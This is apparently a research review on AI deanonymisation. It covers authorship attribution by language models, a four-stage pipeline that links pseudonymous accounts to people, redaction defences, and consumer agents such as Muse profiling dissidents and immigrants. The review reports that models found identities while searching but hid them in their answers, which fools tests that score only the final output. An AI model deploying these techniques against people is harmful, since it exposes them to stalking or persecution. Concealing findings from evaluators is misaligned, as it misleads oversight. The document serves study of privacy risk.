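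That forecast now looks too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated what a model has stored from what it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as known if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. But without thinking, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts.

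Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63% and 85% of the stored facts. In models built for thinking, extra thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly. Even a little-read Wikipedia page is more prominent than a Reddit user who has posted forty times, so for ordinary people the main limit may still be whether a model has stored the facts at all.

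Calderon and colleagues also found that models have more trouble recalling a fact in reverse, from the second thing mentioned in the source to the first. Naming an author often requires this kind of recall, because a byline or username usually comes before the text. The difficulty disappeared when the models could choose from several answers, which may partly explain why the list of reviewers helped Fable 5.2 so much.

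### What more reasoning adds

Desai and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning effort on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, chosen to cover all levels of familiarity. The groups below are based on each model's own ratings.

| Familiarity rating | Fable 5.2: low, medium, high, maximum effort | Opus 5.5: low, maximum | Gemini 4 Argon: none, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar (0 to 0.5) | 0%, 0%, 0%, 8% | 0%, 0.5% | 5%, 8% |
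| A little familiar (0.75 to 1.5) | 8%, 7%, 18%, 38% | 11%, 34% | 28%, 40% |
| Moderately familiar (1.75 to 2.5) | 70%, 72%, 71%, 85% | 61%, 76% | 57%, 64% |
| Very familiar (2.75 to 3) | 88%, 90%, 90%, 89% | 76%, 88% | 71%, 82% |

All three models gained most on accounts they knew a little. Fable 5.2's accuracy hardly changed on the accounts it knew best, because low effort was already enough. The rise from 8% to 38% is based on only a few accounts. On the 19 accounts with valid answers at both effort settings, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 44.2%. The Claude models ran through Claude Code for this comparison, where Fable 5.2 refuses more often. The table excludes refusals.

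Reasoning can help a model recall facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall* by turning reasoning on and off in the same models. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with a meaningless phrase, repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on short factual questions still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so extra computation helps even without meaningful text. The benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens of filler and never matched that of real reasoning.

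Most of the remaining benefit comes from the related facts the model writes down as it reasons, which make the answer easier to retrieve. When Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the model only a list of those facts, it regained most of the benefit. For an unsigned comment, the related facts might be who the regulars in a forum are and what they usually argue about. But inventing facts while reasoning made the model more likely to give a wrong final answer.

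### Who becomes identifiable next

Comparing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, shows where accuracy is rising. The comparison below measures Reddit users' visibility by their number of posts and comments in the same forum over a year, and fiction writers' visibility by their number of ratings on the book site Goodreads.

| Writer | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
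| Reddit, no posts | 0% | 2% |
| Reddit, 1 to 50 | 7% | 13% |
| Reddit, 51 to 200 | 18% | 33% |
| Reddit, 201 to 500 | 29% | 54% |
| Reddit, over 500 | 36% | 69% |
| Fiction, no Goodreads profile | 0% | 4% |
| Fiction, under 100 ratings | 3% | 18% |
| Fiction, 100 to 999 | 9% | 24% |
| Fiction, 1,000 to 10,000 | 21% | 50% |
| Fiction, over 10,000 | 91% | 100% |

Some of Fable 5.2's lead may come from its higher reasoning effort. Models already identify the famous novelists in this test. The largest gains are among busy Reddit users and writers with a modest readership, and the pattern suggests that they will be the next to become identifiable, since accuracy for them can still rise. People with 1 to 50 posts wrote nearly half of the Reddit comments in the test, so a small rise in accuracy for them would expose many more people.

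Those gains could come from storing more facts or from recalling them better. Calderon and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Recall could improve without a larger model. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that further training with rewards for correct answers improves recall.

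Someone who has written almost nothing in public should remain hard to name by this method, because a model can't work out by reasoning what it never learned. If they start publishing later, they lose that protection, even for texts they wrote earlier. The ICML reviewers wrote their reviews in 2020, and anything they have published under their own names since then may have helped the models of 2026 recognise them. Deleting old posts doesn't change models that have already trained on them.

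### When a model's answer can be trusted

Each model also stated how confident it was. On the public texts, some models' stated confidence distinguished good answers from bad ones far better than others' did.

| Model | All answers correct | Answers with stated confidence of 25% or more | Of those, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 25.0% | 86.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% |
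| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 72.0% | 7.4% |

Fable 5.2's stated confidence is too low. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Keeping only those answers would remove nearly all of the wrong names but only a fifth of the correct ones, reducing the share of texts whose writers are correctly named from 27% to about 22%. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% of DeepSeek's.

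All of these texts came from people who publish under a name or post under a username, so precision would probably be lower for a collection with fewer recognisable writers.

Fable 5.2's correct answers are also fairly stable. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It was right every time on 25% of the comments and wrong every time on 63%, often giving a different wrong name from one run to the next.

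### Rewriting a text, and letting AI write it

Research on *adversarial stylometry* found that non-experts could defeat several stylometric methods just by disguising their style or imitating someone else's. Language models also use what a writer says, so changing style may not be enough to stay anonymous.

Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite the texts to make the style less identifiable while keeping the meaning. They did this twice for each text, then averaged the results.

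| Texts | Attributing model | Original | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private reviews | Opus 5.5 | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Public reviews | Opus 5.5 | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |

Rewriting protected private reviewers best and paper authors least, perhaps because a paper's methods and citations remain when the wording changes. It did little for well-known writers. Of the 34 stories by people Opus 5.5 knew very well, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after. Fable 5.2, the strongest model, wasn't part of this test, so rewriting may protect less against it.

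AI-written text is much harder to attribute to a person. Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-written, and the models named the reviewer for 1% to 4% of them. Fable 5.2's accuracy was 45% on reviews labelled human, 24% on those labelled mixed and 3.5% on those labelled AI. For papers, the figures were 85%, 41% and 13%.

Accuracy falls far more when AI writes the review than when a review is rewritten. A rewritten review keeps the reviewer's own opinions, while one written by AI may contain few of them. People who have AI write their reviews may also be less well known, which would exaggerate the effect. As more people write with AI, average accuracy on new public text could fall even while models get better at recognising human writers. A test that doesn't separate human text from AI text would mix up the two trends.

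### Blind review

In double-blind review, authors and referees don't know each other's identities. Desai and colleagues' results mainly threaten the referees, who could face retaliation from people whose papers they rejected. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) examines the danger to authors.

In tests reported in August 2026, two open models had to pick a paper's author from five candidates, using only the title and abstract and no tools. The papers dated from after the models' training. Qwen2.5-72B chose the right author 42% of the time when the four wrong candidates worked on similar subjects, and 69% of the time when they were picked at random from many fields. Much of its success therefore comes from matching topics to people.

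Twenty graduate researchers did the same task with five machine-learning papers each and were right only 11% of the time. Gloire and Mitra describe the model's score as nearly four times as high. But random guessing would score 20%, and 100 answers would rarely fall so far below that by luck alone. The choice of candidates or the scoring of ties may have worked against the participants. Comparing the model with chance is safer, and its score is about twice what guessing would achieve.

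More deliberation lowered accuracy in this study. The share of correct first choices fell to 35% when one model revised the other's answers. This doesn't contradict the gains from reasoning on Reddit, because the models here were older and had little text to work from, and having one model revise another's answers is different from letting one model think for longer.

Gloire and Mitra also found almost no difference between senior and junior authors, which seems to conflict with the importance of exposure. They checked whether a shortlist of about two names out of five included the right author. It did 54% of the time for senior authors and 52% for junior ones, compared with about 40% for random choice. Since both results were only a little above chance, the test could easily miss the effect of fame. Among the private reviews that Desai and colleagues collected, Opus 5.5 correctly identified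 the reviewer for 66% of the standard reviews by the two most senior reviewers and 23% of those by the other four.

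## Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

With web search, a model can look for anyone whose town, job and hobbies match what an account reveals, even if that person wasn't in its training data. Lermen and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this ability in February 2026. They gave an AI agent access to the open web and also built a fixed procedure for matching one large set of profiles against another.

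### An agent on the open web

The agent received a summary of someone's posts and had to work out who had written them. Lermen and colleagues chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that the agent's answers could be checked. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames, personal web addresses and anything else that would directly identify the user. It left in places, universities, hobbies, technical skills and the names of colleagues.

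They ran the same kind of test on two small groups of Reddit users and on a set of published interviews:

| Targets | Number | Right | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking CV advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed for Anthropic | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

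The agent declined to answer for nearly everyone else. It probably did worst on the people seeking CV advice because many of them wrote about software engineering in general terms and rarely mentioned an employer or project.

The scientists are the only people in the table who hadn't made their identities public. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work, with some details redacted. Of the 125 scientists, Lermen and colleagues chose the 33 who discussed their past research. The agent proposed 11 names, and the researchers rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic record. They relied on their own judgement for the other nine because they had no list of true identities to check against. A month before this study, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported matches between six of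 24 such interviews and specific published works. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity.

Lermen and colleagues kept the agent, its prompts and its tool settings private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't rerun the same test with a newer model to see how much the score has risen. The agent's result also reflects the combined skill of the language model and the search engine, which is one reason the researchers built a second method.

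### Matching in four stages

The second method starts with a named person and looks for their pseudonymous account. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and a pool of about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts, including at least one for each person. They again removed direct identifiers from the accounts.

In the first stage, extraction, a language model condenses years of posts into a short biography that someone could compare with a CV. The search stage turns every biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing embeddings takes so little computation that the search can cover all 89,000 accounts, and it produces a shortlist of the 100 closest.

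In the reasoning stage, a model picks one account from the shortlist, or none. In this test, Grok 4.1 Fast made the choice and the more capable GPT-5.2 then checked it. Embeddings can capture that two people build databases in Berlin, while a reasoning model can also detect that one of them was still at school when the other changed careers. The last stage, calibration, gives each proposed match a confidence score so the system can withhold doubtful ones.

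For comparison, the researchers adapted the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used on the Netflix ratings. It compared people on 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. These are the shares of the 987 people whose accounts each method found:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
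| With GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the three approaches find about 1, 43 and 445 people. The classical method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores didn't distinguish those correct matches from the wrong ones. The method probably failed because a fixed list of attributes discards too much of what makes a person distinctive. Lack of a language model wasn't the cause, since one had already extracted the 332 attributes from the Hacker News posts.

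The 45.1% figure is not very solid. With 445 correct matches, 99% precision allows only four wrong ones, so one more confident mistake can move the threshold a long way. When Lermen and colleagues varied the size of the pool, what appears to be the same method reached only 33.0% at 99% precision on the full 89,000 accounts, well outside the 42% to 48% margin of error they give for the main result. At 90% precision, the two experiments agree to within about one percentage point, so those figures are safer to rely on.

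This test can't separate the contributions of the last two stages, because GPT-5.2 both checked each match and supplied the confidence score.

### Two halves of one account

An experiment on Reddit histories does separate them. Lermen and colleagues took users with at least three years of activity and 200 comments, split each history in two, removed a year of comments around the split, and treated the halves as separate accounts. The task was to match 5,000 earlier halves to their later halves in a pool of 10,000. The other 5,000 in the pool belonged to different people. Someone who abandons one account and later opens another would leave a similar pair of histories.

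| Stages used | Recall at 90% precision | At 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extraction and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning added | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Calibration added | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Here the classical method compared the forums where people had posted. In the reasoning stage, Gemini 3 Pro chose among the 15 closest candidates. The correct candidate was on that shortlist for about 80% of users, so later stages could correctly match at most about 80% of them.

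At 99% precision, calibration, or working out which matches to trust, added 18 points, while reasoning added four. To calibrate, GPT-5-mini compared proposed matches two at a time and judged which was more convincing, and the researchers used thousands of these judgments to rank the matches. The ranking only works with a large batch of targets, so it would suit an organisation going through a whole forum better than a stalker looking for one person.

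A third dataset gave the models far less information. It covered 9,781 Reddit users who posted both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones during 2024. In the search stage, the models saw only film titles, estimated ratings and dates. When checking a match, they also saw the text of users' reviews. Every user had mentioned at least one film in both places, and 48% had exactly one such film. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort reached 8.5% recall at 90% precision.

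Recall rose steeply with the amount people wrote, which the average doesn't show. It was 3.1% for users with one film in common, 23.2% for those with five to nine and 48.1% for the 241 users with ten or more. A person who never mentions a job or a town can still become easy to match by discussing enough films.

Reasoning effort made the most difference when there was little evidence or the required precision was very high. In the film test, raising GPT-5.2's effort from low to high increased recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99%. In the LinkedIn test, higher effort made no difference to recall at 90% precision but added nine percentage points at 99%.

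Lermen and colleagues take these gains as some evidence that the models weren't simply remembering Reddit and Hacker News from training. The argument is fairly weak, since Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall facts. A better argument is that the LinkedIn profiles were probably not in the training data, so a model would have had to link the two accounts itself.

The ranking method that did so well on split histories did poorly on films. At 99% precision it found only 0.7% of users, against about 3% when the researchers relied on GPT-5.2's own confidence. They note that GPT-5-mini, which did the ranking, is a much weaker model than GPT-5.2. Calibration may therefore improve with a better model, even if the procedure stays the same.

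### Growing the pool

A real searcher would often face far more than 89,000 candidates. To see how quickly performance falls, Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with smaller pools, always keeping the right account in. These are the figures for recall at 90% precision:

| Accounts in pool | Full method, high reasoning effort | Search only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
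| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

Recall falls roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the pool size, so each tenfold increase costs about the same number of points. For the full method, the researchers' best-fitting line is

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of accounts. It gives 45% for a pool of one million and 27% for 100 million.

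A line drawn through only the 1,000 and 89,000 results gives different estimates. Between those two pools, N grows by 1.95 factors of ten and recall falls by 13.1 points, or about 6.7 points per factor of ten. One million is three factors of ten above 1,000, so recall there would be 68.3 − 3 × 6.7, or about 48%. At 100 million, which is five factors of ten above 1,000, recall would be 68.3 − 5 × 6.7, or about 35%.

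The difference comes from the two smallest pools. A line fitted to the four largest forecasts 49% and 35%, almost the same as the two-point line. Leaving out the two smallest is arguably justified, because a shortlist of 100 includes everyone in a pool of 10 or 100, so the search stage can't lose the right account. But dropping the 1,000-account pool as well brings the forecast back down to 46% and 29%.

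All of these choices are defensible. Their estimates agree to within four percentage points at one million accounts, about 11 times the largest pool tested. At 100 million, the estimates range from about a quarter to about a third, depending on which of the six data points one trusts. That eight-point difference is large for an estimate of around 30%.

The line may not stay straight, either. In Rocher and colleagues' example, accuracy falls to about 21% among 10,000 people, where a straight line through the results for 100 and 1,000 people would have predicted 61%. Accuracy in a real pool could also be higher than the line predicts. Many Hacker News users are programmers who resemble one another, but a pool of 100 million people would be more varied, and many of the additional people would be easy to rule out.

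For split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues extrapolated from pools of 100 to 10,000 candidates to about 35% recall at one million, which they call a coarse estimate with large margins of error. The measurements support a more modest claim, that expanding the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates lowers the full method's recall by only 13 points, so a forum with tens of thousands of members doesn't provide much anonymity.

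### When most targets have no match

In all the results so far, the right answer was in the pool. Lermen and colleagues use π for the share of targets who have a match there, and derive precision from π and three rates:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is recall. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of findable targets whom the system links to the wrong person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of unfindable targets for whom the system names anyone. The numerator of the fraction counts correct matches, and the denominator counts every match the system reports.

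Suppose TPR is 0.45, FMR is 0.01 and FPIR is 0.005. These rates are invented, but they would describe a careful system. With 100,000 targets, it would report the following:

| π | Findable targets | Correct matches | Wrong matches, findable | Wrong matches, unfindable | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 450 | 89% |
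| 0.001 | 100 | 45 | 1 | about 500 | 8% |

The system is equally good in every row. In the last row, false alarms are still rare per person, but they far outnumber the 45 correct matches because 99,900 people can trigger them.

Lermen and colleagues find that their method keeps a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 has a match. This sounds much more alarming than the example but is consistent with it, because the example kept the confidence threshold the same while π fell. Lermen and colleagues raise the threshold as matches become rarer, which keeps precision high but loses most of the recall.

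However, the sample is too small to support the figure for the case where only one target in 10,000 is findable. At 9% recall, a precision of 90% allows at most about one false alarm per million unfindable targets. The researchers tested about 5,000 such targets, so a single false alarm would have put the rate 200 times too high, and the method must have made none at the threshold they used. But no false alarms in 5,000 attempts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about one in 1,700, which would put precision below 2%.

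The result does show that about 9% of the true matches were more convincing than any match proposed for the 5,000 users who had no match. That is already worrying for people with very distinctive histories. Checking whether nine in ten answers would be right when matches are this rare would require testing the method on millions of users who have no match.

### Are the people in these tests easier to find?

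The main objection to these results is that programmers who link to LinkedIn from their Hacker News profiles are not trying to stay anonymous, and probably reveal more about themselves in their posts. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate recall, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar for average users, because a well-calibrated system should not make wrong guesses about them more often.

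Their own results give that expectation mixed support. The web agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 3% of those seeking CV advice and 20% of the academics. The last figure comes from only five mistakes among 25 people, so it may be partly due to chance, but it hardly suggests a constant rate. Everyone in those three groups could in principle be found, so the agent's rate of false alarms on people who have left no trace under their own names is still unknown, and that rate matters most when π is small.

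The split histories avoid the problem of self-linked accounts because the researchers chose users only for their activity, but splitting an account introduces a different bias. Both halves show the same openness and interests, while someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness or a bad marriage may avoid mentioning hobbies they discuss on the first. The 67% recall on that test is best read as a figure for people who make no effort to keep two accounts separate.

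The interviews are a rare test on people who were not selected for being easy to find. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) applied Li's method to all 1,250 interviews and could verify an identification for 53 of them, or 4%. That count includes interviews they could only narrow down to a small group, such as one paper's co-authors. In *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Wen and Li went through the full set again with several rounds of checking and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

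The success rate was 27% among scientists chosen because they discussed their research, but only 3% to 4% among professionals in general. The lower rate is closer to the risk an ordinary person faces from a single published conversation. That rate leaves out any correct identifications the researchers couldn't verify, so the true rate could be higher. An interview also contains much less information than the years of comments on a typical Reddit account, and Anthropic had warned these participants about identifying details.

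The objection therefore holds against any claim that AI can now unmask two-thirds of pseudonymous users, but it is weaker against the claim that trying has become far cheaper. At a few dollars per attempt, someone can try everyone in a dataset and keep the few who can be identified, as the searches of the full interview set show.

### Tests with later models

Nobody seems to have rerun Lermen and colleagues' matching tests with newer models. The closest thing to a follow-up is Wen and Li's main experiment, which covers 15 combinations of model and settings. To get known identities, they took 822 people who had introduced themselves on IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives, and had linked to their own pages. GPT-5.4-mini then used facts from those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person, and the researchers redacted any direct identifiers they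 found. Human judges told these interviews from real ones 49% of the time, no better than chance.

The five best configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Two of the five used models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, both at maximum reasoning effort. Even a company that can refuse requests to its own service can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

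These scores are weak evidence of how easily the average person could be identified. The interviewees had publicised themselves, and the facts in each interview came from web pages that a search engine could find again. Wen and Li blocked results from the IAmA forum, but not from those pages. The 3.4% from real interviews is a much better guide to the risk from an unselected dataset.

The experiment is more useful for explaining where the ability comes from. Web search improved precision and recall in all four models that Wen and Li tested both with and without it. Without search, three of the models still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees from parametric knowledge alone. Search also changed how sure the models were:

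| Model, maximum reasoning effort | Interviews with a high-confidence name, no search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 12.3% | 39.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.6% | 35.2% |

About 90% or more of those high-confidence names were right in every case, so search mainly increased the number of people these two models named with high confidence. Without search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash still made confident claims, but the precision of its most confident answers fell from 99% to 55%.

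When the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified them more than 88% of the time. Getting that person to appear was harder. This may explain why the top five configurations, which all used the same search service, finished within 1.3 points of one another. A stronger model might gain little on this test unless it also searches better or has access to more data.

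Removing names from a text doesn't offer much protection. After Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model could still identify 85% of a sample of interviews that had been identifiable before. When Li and colleagues ran the 53 real interviews through standard redaction software, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash could each still identify between 26 and 40 of the interviewees. When a language model looked for the details that made each interview identifiable and rewrote only those, the number fell to between zero and seven. In a text about someone's work, the identifying detail is often an unusual project or method, which software that looks for names misses.

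False details protect people better than missing ones, but not completely. Replacing the identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy. Several models identified contradictions among the facts and attributed them to transcription errors.

Telling the model to respect privacy had the largest effect, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6% on interviews chosen because they were identifiable. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it while searching. Some configurations scored 0% for naming people but retrieved the right person for up to 62% of the interviews. A test that scores only the final answer would rate such a model as harmless, even though it can identify people and only withholds their names.

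### Agents that anyone can use

Research agents take some skill to build, but on 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for the general public that can search the company's own social networks. *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником* (Antipov, 2026) describes a two-day test in which journalists asked Muse to find members of various groups, including Iranian dissidents and undocumented immigrants. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request, and sometimes added a full name or an employer that it had found on the web.

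Muse also connected several pseudonymous accounts to a single owner and matched a private Instagram profile to a real person. It named someone whom news reports had left anonymous for fear of persecution. Its refusals were inconsistent. The journalists chose their own cases and didn't report how often Muse was wrong, so their test shows that an ordinary product can link accounts but doesn't measure its recall or precision.

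Muse's success may depend more on its access to Facebook and Instagram posts than on its model. Meta doesn't give outsiders a general way to search those posts, so a rival assistant with an equally capable model would have much less to work with. In face search, too, access to the right collection can matter more than a better model.

Other agents start from a name and collect everything they can find about the person, including accounts under other names. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), about 140 volunteers agreed to let an agent write a dossier on them using only sources that anyone can query online. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), the agent uncovered an anonymous social media account that one volunteer had long used.

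Another volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false information online, including a wrong birth year and home town and an invented girlfriend thanked in a research paper. The agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer seemed to be practising mild deliberate concealment. It used about 5% of its budget on the girlfriend, and the other decoys had no effect. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a few false facts won't help much when an agent can check them against many true ones.

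The agent's mistakes include false links between accounts and people. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, reports that nearly 97% of the 89 volunteers who reviewed their dossiers in full found at least one error. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. Dossiers average 12,800 words, so even a 3% error rate can leave several false claims in each, and a reader who has confirmed the first few facts may not check the rest. In one case, the agent found a Facebook account that a family had made for its cat and concluded that the account belonged to the volunteer's sister.

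## Does the ability appear suddenly or gradually?

If the ability to identify people grows gradually, tests on current models give some warning of what the next ones will do. If it appears suddenly, a company could test a model, find almost nothing, and then release a successor that can name thousands of people. AI researchers have argued about this since 2022. They use the term "emergence" when an ability seems to appear suddenly at some scale, after near-zero performance below it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still treats the suddenness as contested.

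"Emergent" also has a second meaning, which confuses the argument. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call an ability emergent because nobody trained the model to have it. The ability to name anonymous reviewers is probably emergent in that sense, but it could still have developed gradually.

### The case for sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing at about 10 billion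 parameters or fewer, but far better at 70 to 280 billion.

Their most persuasive example is a test of whether a model understands a word in context. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's later model, PaLM, beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the suggested design changes. Extrapolating from GPT-3's flat results would therefore have given the wrong forecast.

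### The case that scoring creates the jumps

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each token right with probability

p = e^(−(N/c)^α)

where c and α are constants and α is negative, so that p rises smoothly with N. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, accuracy is roughly p^L. For a long answer, p^L stays near zero until p is high and then climbs steeply.

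Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, counting wrong digits instead of wrong sums, and the jump became a smooth rise. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a partly correct answer.

Small tests can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. When Schaeffer and colleagues wrote more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance. Identification tests are often small enough to have this problem. Lermen and colleagues' web test, for example, used 338 Hacker News users. An agent that could identify one person in 1,000 would identify no one in 71% of tests that size, but it would identify about 1,000 people among a million accounts.

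Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, accepting that exact matching can disguise steady progress. They found that the probability models gave to correct answers rose even while their scores stayed flat, but noted that this doesn't predict the scale at which scores will start to rise. They also pointed to jumps on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't need to get a long string of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model assigns are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

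### Jumps that survive finer scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found some jumps that finer scoring doesn't remove. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared their scores with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On the exam sets MMLU and C-Eval (MMLU's Chinese counterpart) and on two sets of maths word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. For the exam sets, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

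The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it can improve without the model learning anything about the question. Suppose a model gives 25% to the right option and 75% to one of three wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, and lower is better. If it spreads its probability evenly over all four options, the score improves to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, although it still gives the right option only 25%. This weakens the LaMDA evidence against emergence but doesn't affect the arithmetic evidence.

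Even so, scores in Du and colleagues' tests rose gradually once past the threshold, and eight of the 12 tests had no threshold. One of the eight was TriviaQA, in which a model answers trivia questions from memory and only exact matches count. Naming an author from memory is closer to this than to their other tests, so their results suggest that it should improve gradually. Following a chain of clues, as an agent has to, is more like solving the maths problems, where scores stayed flat at first.

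Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) combine the two positions in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that hadn't. The share that had learned one rose gradually with size. A company that trains only one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump, at a size that depends partly on chance.

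The two groups still appeared under continuous measures. They also appeared when Zhao and colleagues took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layer and retrained it 80 times. Some copies scored nearly 0% on MMLU because they never learned to answer in multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. With 1.5 billion parameters, every copy scored around chance level or above. Much of this jump comes from learning the answer format, which also distorted several of the geolocation scores.

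Other recent work supports the idea that abrupt changes happen inside a model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes sudden reorganisations that do not show up in ordinary loss curves. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities appear at random points in training in Pythia, a family of open models. Changing a few attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to use, made an ability appear earlier than it otherwise would have. Larger models learned the necessary patterns sooner on average. All of these experiments used fairly small models, and none involved identifying people.

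### The same guesses, smooth or abrupt

The effect of scoring is easy to see in geolocation. Suppose that each new model cuts the median error to a tenth of the previous one's, and that about two-thirds of its errors always fall between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. In this invented example, the scores would be:

| Median error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 km | 0.1% | 5% |
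| 100 km | 2% | 27% |
| 10 km | 16% | 65% |
| 1 km | 50% | 92% |
| 0.1 km | 84% | 99% |

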